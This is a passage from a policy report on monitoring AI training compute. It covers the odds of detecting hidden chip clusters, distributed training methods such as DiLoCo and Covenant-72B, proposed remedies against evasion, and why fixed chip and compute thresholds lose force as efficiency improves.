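| Years of searching | Chance of detection if failures are independent | Chance of detection if the methods fail together |
|---|---|---|
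| 1 | 50% | 43% |
| 3 | 88% | 65% |
| 5 | 97% | 74% |

The difference matters most to a monitor who has found nothing. Suppose the monitor initially saw a 20% chance of a hidden cluster. After five years without an alarm, that estimate falls to 0.7% if the methods fail independently, but only to 6% if they fail together, because the clusters that survive five years of searching are nearly all well hidden.

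A new method therefore helps most when concealment does not affect it. Adding a sixth method with a 15% chance of detection per year, however well the state hid the cluster, would raise the chance of detection within five years from 74% to 89%. A sixth method that also averaged 15% but was weakened by good concealment, like the others, would raise it only to 78%. Chip records from a factory in a third country might be nearly unaffected by concealment, since the state hiding the cluster does not control them.

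A state that wants to stay hidden has to succeed against every method every year. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* builds on this point with a model by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. But the state knows more about its own concealment than the monitor does. If it is confident that it hides well, it faces a 12% chance of detection in the first year, so the loss from being caught would have to be about eight times the expected gain to deter it. A government that expected one year of secret training to give it a decisive lead might accept that risk.

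Monitors also have to decide what counts as detection. If each of the five methods has a 5% chance per year of raising a false alarm about a country with no hidden cluster, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 72%. A rival that responded to any alarm with sabotage would probably attack an innocent site, the second danger that AI Frontiers describes. Requiring alarms from two methods in the same year would cut the chance of a false detection to about 2% a year, but even if the methods fail independently, it would also cut the chance of detecting a real cluster from 50% a year to 13%. A single alarm is therefore more useful as a reason to order new images or request a challenge inspection than as grounds for an accusation.

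## When training is spread over many sites

The search for a hidden cluster assumes that the chips are in one place. In distributed training, chips at several sites train one model together over slower links than those inside a cluster. Companies want this because few places can supply enough electricity for their largest projects. It makes monitoring harder because each site can be smaller than the cluster it replaces. Clark warned in *Import AI 398*, a February 2025 issue of his AI research newsletter, that much AI policy relies on watching large data centers and that distributed training undermines this approach.

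### Why training has stayed in one place

In ordinary training, the chips have to exchange updates after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long training would take if they did this over home internet connections, which upload about 60 megabits a second. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), one exchange would take about eight days. Training takes about 235,000 exchanges, so the whole run would last about 5,000 years.

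Faster links shorten the exchange of data, but distance still adds a delay to every training step. The chips also have to wait for each other, so one faulty chip can delay the rest. Keeping the chips at one site reduces these delays and lets one team of technicians maintain all the chips.

### Exchanging updates less often

The best-known way around this is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

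1. Each group of chips receives its own copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each group trains its copy separately for a number of steps, *H*.
3. The groups report how much their copies have changed, and the system averages the changes.
4. The system uses the average to update the shared model, and every group starts the next round from the new version.

The groups communicate once every *H* steps instead of at every step, so traffic falls by a factor of *H*. Epoch AI reports that *H* can be as high as 500 with only a small loss of performance. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that communicating less makes the combined update worse. The loss grows with the number of groups. Going from one group to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI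 extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster, though nobody has tested close to that many.

In a newer version, the groups no longer wait for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a central program that combines the updates once enough groups have sent theirs. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, the chips spent 40% of their time on useful work as a single group and 86% when split into 16 groups. Companies therefore have a reason to develop loosely connected training even for chips in the same building, so the methods will probably keep improving whether or not anyone wants to hide a cluster.

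### The largest public runs

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the largest finished training run over the public internet. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight B200 chips. They trained for 20 minutes, exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, and repeated this until the model had processed 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The model scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text. According to *ImportAI 449*, users would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

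In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports that his company trained a larger model on single chips in five American data centers, at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. The company stopped after two days, when the model had processed about a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B. The run was a test of the system, and parameter counts alone make such tests look more important than they are.

For comparison, the last row of the table shows a conventional run by Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford. The run's planned size comes from Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026).

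| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Chips | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B, over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 160 B200s at full participation | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B, over the internet | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s | About 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Marin, conventional (planned) | 535 billion, with 23 billion active at a time | 18.75 trillion | 792 GB200s | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |

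Marin's run would use more than five times as much computing as Covenant-72B, and the leading companies use far more than Marin. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest models. But it found that the computing used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the leading models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

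Epoch AI doubts that this will happen before 2030. It thinks the bandwidth problem is solvable, but that networks of volunteers and small companies will struggle to assemble enough chips. That difficulty is a good reason to expect such networks to stay behind, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of a state that already has the chips.

### A few large linked sites

The biggest companies are linking data centers that are already very large. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, says Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth over $10 billion to connect its data centers. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model at several data centers, though it is unclear how many there were or how far apart they were.

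Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a 10-gigawatt network of 23 data centers joined by 4,800 km of fibre. Epoch AI concludes that companies could train a model across such a network and so avoid the limits of any one local grid. The sites would average about 435 MW, three times what the 100,000-H100 cluster needs, so a monitor could find each of them from overhead.

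The harder task is to recognise that the sites are working together. A common owner and new fibre routes between the sites are clues but not proof, because cloud companies also use fibre to copy customers' data between sites. If an inspector had electricity readings from two sites, matching dips in power might reveal that both were pausing to exchange updates, but methods like Decoupled DiLoCo do not need the sites to pause at the same time.

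A treaty can avoid part of this problem by counting chips by who owns them and how they are connected. If the limit were 100,000 chips per site, a company with 30,000 chips at each of four linked sites would comply, even though it could use 120,000 chips for one training run.

### Many small sites

Satellite images help much less when the sites are too small to stand out from ordinary buildings. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training while using only groups of chips too small to require registration.

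Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases this on a simulation that he acknowledges goes far beyond the evidence. Covenant-72B used about one-hundredth as much computing as the runs he expects to be feasible. He estimated the efficiency losses from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times larger, with up to 250 times as many copies. He considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ operations.

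Some of his assumptions also favour the evader, such as plentiful good training text and up to two years to train. Others were too pessimistic about what an evader could do. Covenant-72B, which appeared after he had built the simulator, compressed its updates far more than he had assumed possible without much loss of quality.

The conclusion is much better supported for low limits than for high ones. Covenant-72B used about half of the 10²⁴ operations that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow, so a run would need just over twice as many operations to exceed that limit. California's law applies above 10²⁶ operations, about 200 times as many as Covenant-72B used. Covenant-72B also did not show that such a run could avoid registration, because eight B200s equal about 20 H100e and the draft treaty would require registration above 16.

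### How Rahman rates the remedies

Rahman rates six possible remedies by how well they would work if a government introduced them.

| Remedy | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration threshold based on memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
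| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |

He recommends the first four. The ratings are his judgement, because the simulator calculates how well the training would work, not how likely a monitor is to notice it.

A registry works well here because spreading training over many sites wastes computing power. Epoch AI estimates that eight separate groups would need about 150,000 H100e to match a single cluster of 100,000, so 50% more chips would have to be missing from the registry. Location checks would make evasion harder still, but many existing chips don't support them, and a developer could combine those chips with newer ones. A state may also have its own chip factories, which is a good reason for the lower rating.

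Whistleblowers become more useful as the number of sites grows, because someone has to buy, install and repair the equipment at each one. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers, and Rahman wants similar rewards for people who report unauthorised training. He may be a little optimistic, since a technician who sees only one small site may not know it is part of anything larger. He rates these programmes low against a state because a foreign government can't easily reach or protect the people involved.

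The memory threshold would cover groups of older chips that can hold a large model but are too slow to exceed a limit on computing speed. Rahman would require registration of any group with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. He criticises the draft treaty for omitting a memory limit, although the version described earlier includes one. He estimates that the rule would raise the cost of one large illicit run by about 50% and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The rule would not prevent the run, but there would be more to find using the other methods.

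Challenge inspections could work well because evidence at one site may reveal the others. Rahman advises inspecting suspected sites at the same time, since newer methods let training continue after losing some of its chips. He rates challenge inspections "medium" against states, which seems generous because a state can refuse entry, as Russia did under New START.

Traffic monitoring gets the lowest rating because the content is encrypted and the volume can be smaller than what an ordinary household connection carries. Kryś and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, are slightly more hopeful about detecting runs on rented chips. A developer might divide a run among several cloud companies to keep each part below a reporting limit, much as money launderers split deposits. The companies could perhaps detect this from the amount of data and the addresses, but only if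 they shared information. This approach would not help with chips the developer owned.

The high rating for limits on internet speed as a measure against companies depends on the assumption that a government could enforce them. Rahman does not think a government could, because there are too many customers to audit and fast connections are cheap compared with the chips.

He adds financial investigation and ordinary intelligence work to the four recommended remedies. None of them would stop a determined state alone, but he expects the combination to make it possible to monitor distributed training again. That is plausible for a company but doubtful for a state, because a state's secrecy and control of its own territory would weaken most of the remedies at once.

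### The case that this is not yet a crisis

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about distributed training are overstated. They argue that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a leading model, even if the training is split across several sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips went. Cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of computing power. Anyone building in secret would still need large sites and would have to lay fibre between them, which would be easy to notice.

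The argument about ownership is strong, but later evidence has weakened the one about fibre. When Transformer published the article, the largest model trained with DiLoCo had 10 billion parameters, and Epoch AI's Ege Erdil called training a leading model on a network of ordinary computers almost impossible. Covenant-72B has since been trained over connections of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which require no new construction. It is still far from a leading model, so Erdil's doubts about the largest runs may still be right. But monitors should not count on fibre construction to reveal training spread over many sites.

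The inefficiency of training across many sites is another reason to be less worried about it. Companies keep building giant data centers even though they are hard to power, which suggests that spreading out would make training much less efficient. Rahman agrees that the extra cost is unattractive today, but he is concerned with what developers would do under strict regulation, when the alternative might be not training the model at all. His concern could therefore hold even if Heim and Pilz are right about the present.

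Most of these reassurances are weaker when a state is doing the training. A government can order companies to conceal their purchases, get chips from its own factories, and keep cloud companies from sharing information with foreigners. It can also accept a loss of efficiency that would ruin a business. But it still needs more chips than it would for a single cluster, and any from abroad pass through a supply chain it does not control.

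Reinforcement learning could make it easier for any developer to spread training over many sites. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts. The chips that do this can use a copy of the model that is a few updates old, so they need less contact with the chips that adjust it. In INTELLECT-2, the largest public run of this kind that Epoch AI found, more than 800 machines produced attempts, using four times as much computing as the machines that trained the model. Transformer warns that governments may find training harder to track if reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of it.

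Ansari considers the spread of training across many sites the strongest argument against relying on chips to govern AI. If distributed training keeps scaling, governments could, within a decade, lose the ability to physically detect the largest runs. This is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast, which extends only to 2030 and assumes that the leading companies keep using large data centers.

### Fewer chips for the same capability

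A developer can also use fewer chips without spreading them out, because training methods and hardware keep improving. The table shows this for a model that needed 100,000 H100s in 2024, assuming the same length of run and the threefold yearly gain in training methods mentioned earlier, which Rahman also uses. The chip and power figures follow from the specifications given earlier.

| Year | H100e needed | Newest Nvidia chips needed | IT power |
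|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100,000 H100s | 140 MW |
| 2025 | 33,000 | 13,000 B300s | 29 MW |
| 2026 | 11,000 | 1,300 Rubins | 4.5 MW |

In two years the number of chips falls about 80-fold, and the site shrinks from one that is easy to find by satellite to one below 10 MW, the size at which Clymer's classifier started to miss data centers. The threefold rate is an average for the main stage of training, so the figures for any particular model could differ a good deal.

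Marin shows that small teams can make such gains too. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the team's new design, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text, was 6.7 times as fast as its earlier one in theory and 3.6 times as fast in practice. Because the comparison is with the team's own earlier recipe, it does not measure progress at the leading companies. But the team has only ten full-time employees and publishes its methods. Its current run needs fewer than 800 chips and under 2 MW of IT power, yet in about three months it would reach almost three times the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations.

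A fixed threshold of 100,000 chips therefore becomes less useful over time. Fewer chips are needed each year to reach a given level of capability, so the threshold is too high for a monitor who wants to stop anyone from reaching that level. The leaders' sites also keep growing, so it is becoming too low for a monitor who only wants to know who is ahead.

Limits on training operations have the same problem. Four of the proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten set an outright limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If training efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. To keep covering the same models, governments would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year.

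The number of chips also depends on how long the developer is willing to train. A run that lasts too long is overtaken by one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth attempting:

Longest useful run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of methods + growth rate of spending)

These are continuous growth rates, the natural logarithms of the yearly factors. Computing power per dollar now grows by a factor of 1.37 a year, training methods by 3 and spending on the largest runs by 3.5, which gives about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty would cut these factors to 1.06, 1.5 and 1.03, which gives about two years. Over two years, a developer could do the same computing with less than a fifth of the chips needed to do it in four and a half months. The monitor would also have longer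 to find the run. A search with a 50% chance of success each year has a 23% chance of finding it within four and a half months and a 75% chance within two years.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better methods require governments to lower the limit, while better chips and low-bandwidth training make any given limit harder to enforce. They suggest studying whether restrictions such as bans on some research could slow the rate at which the limit has to fall, but do not estimate how much time this would gain.
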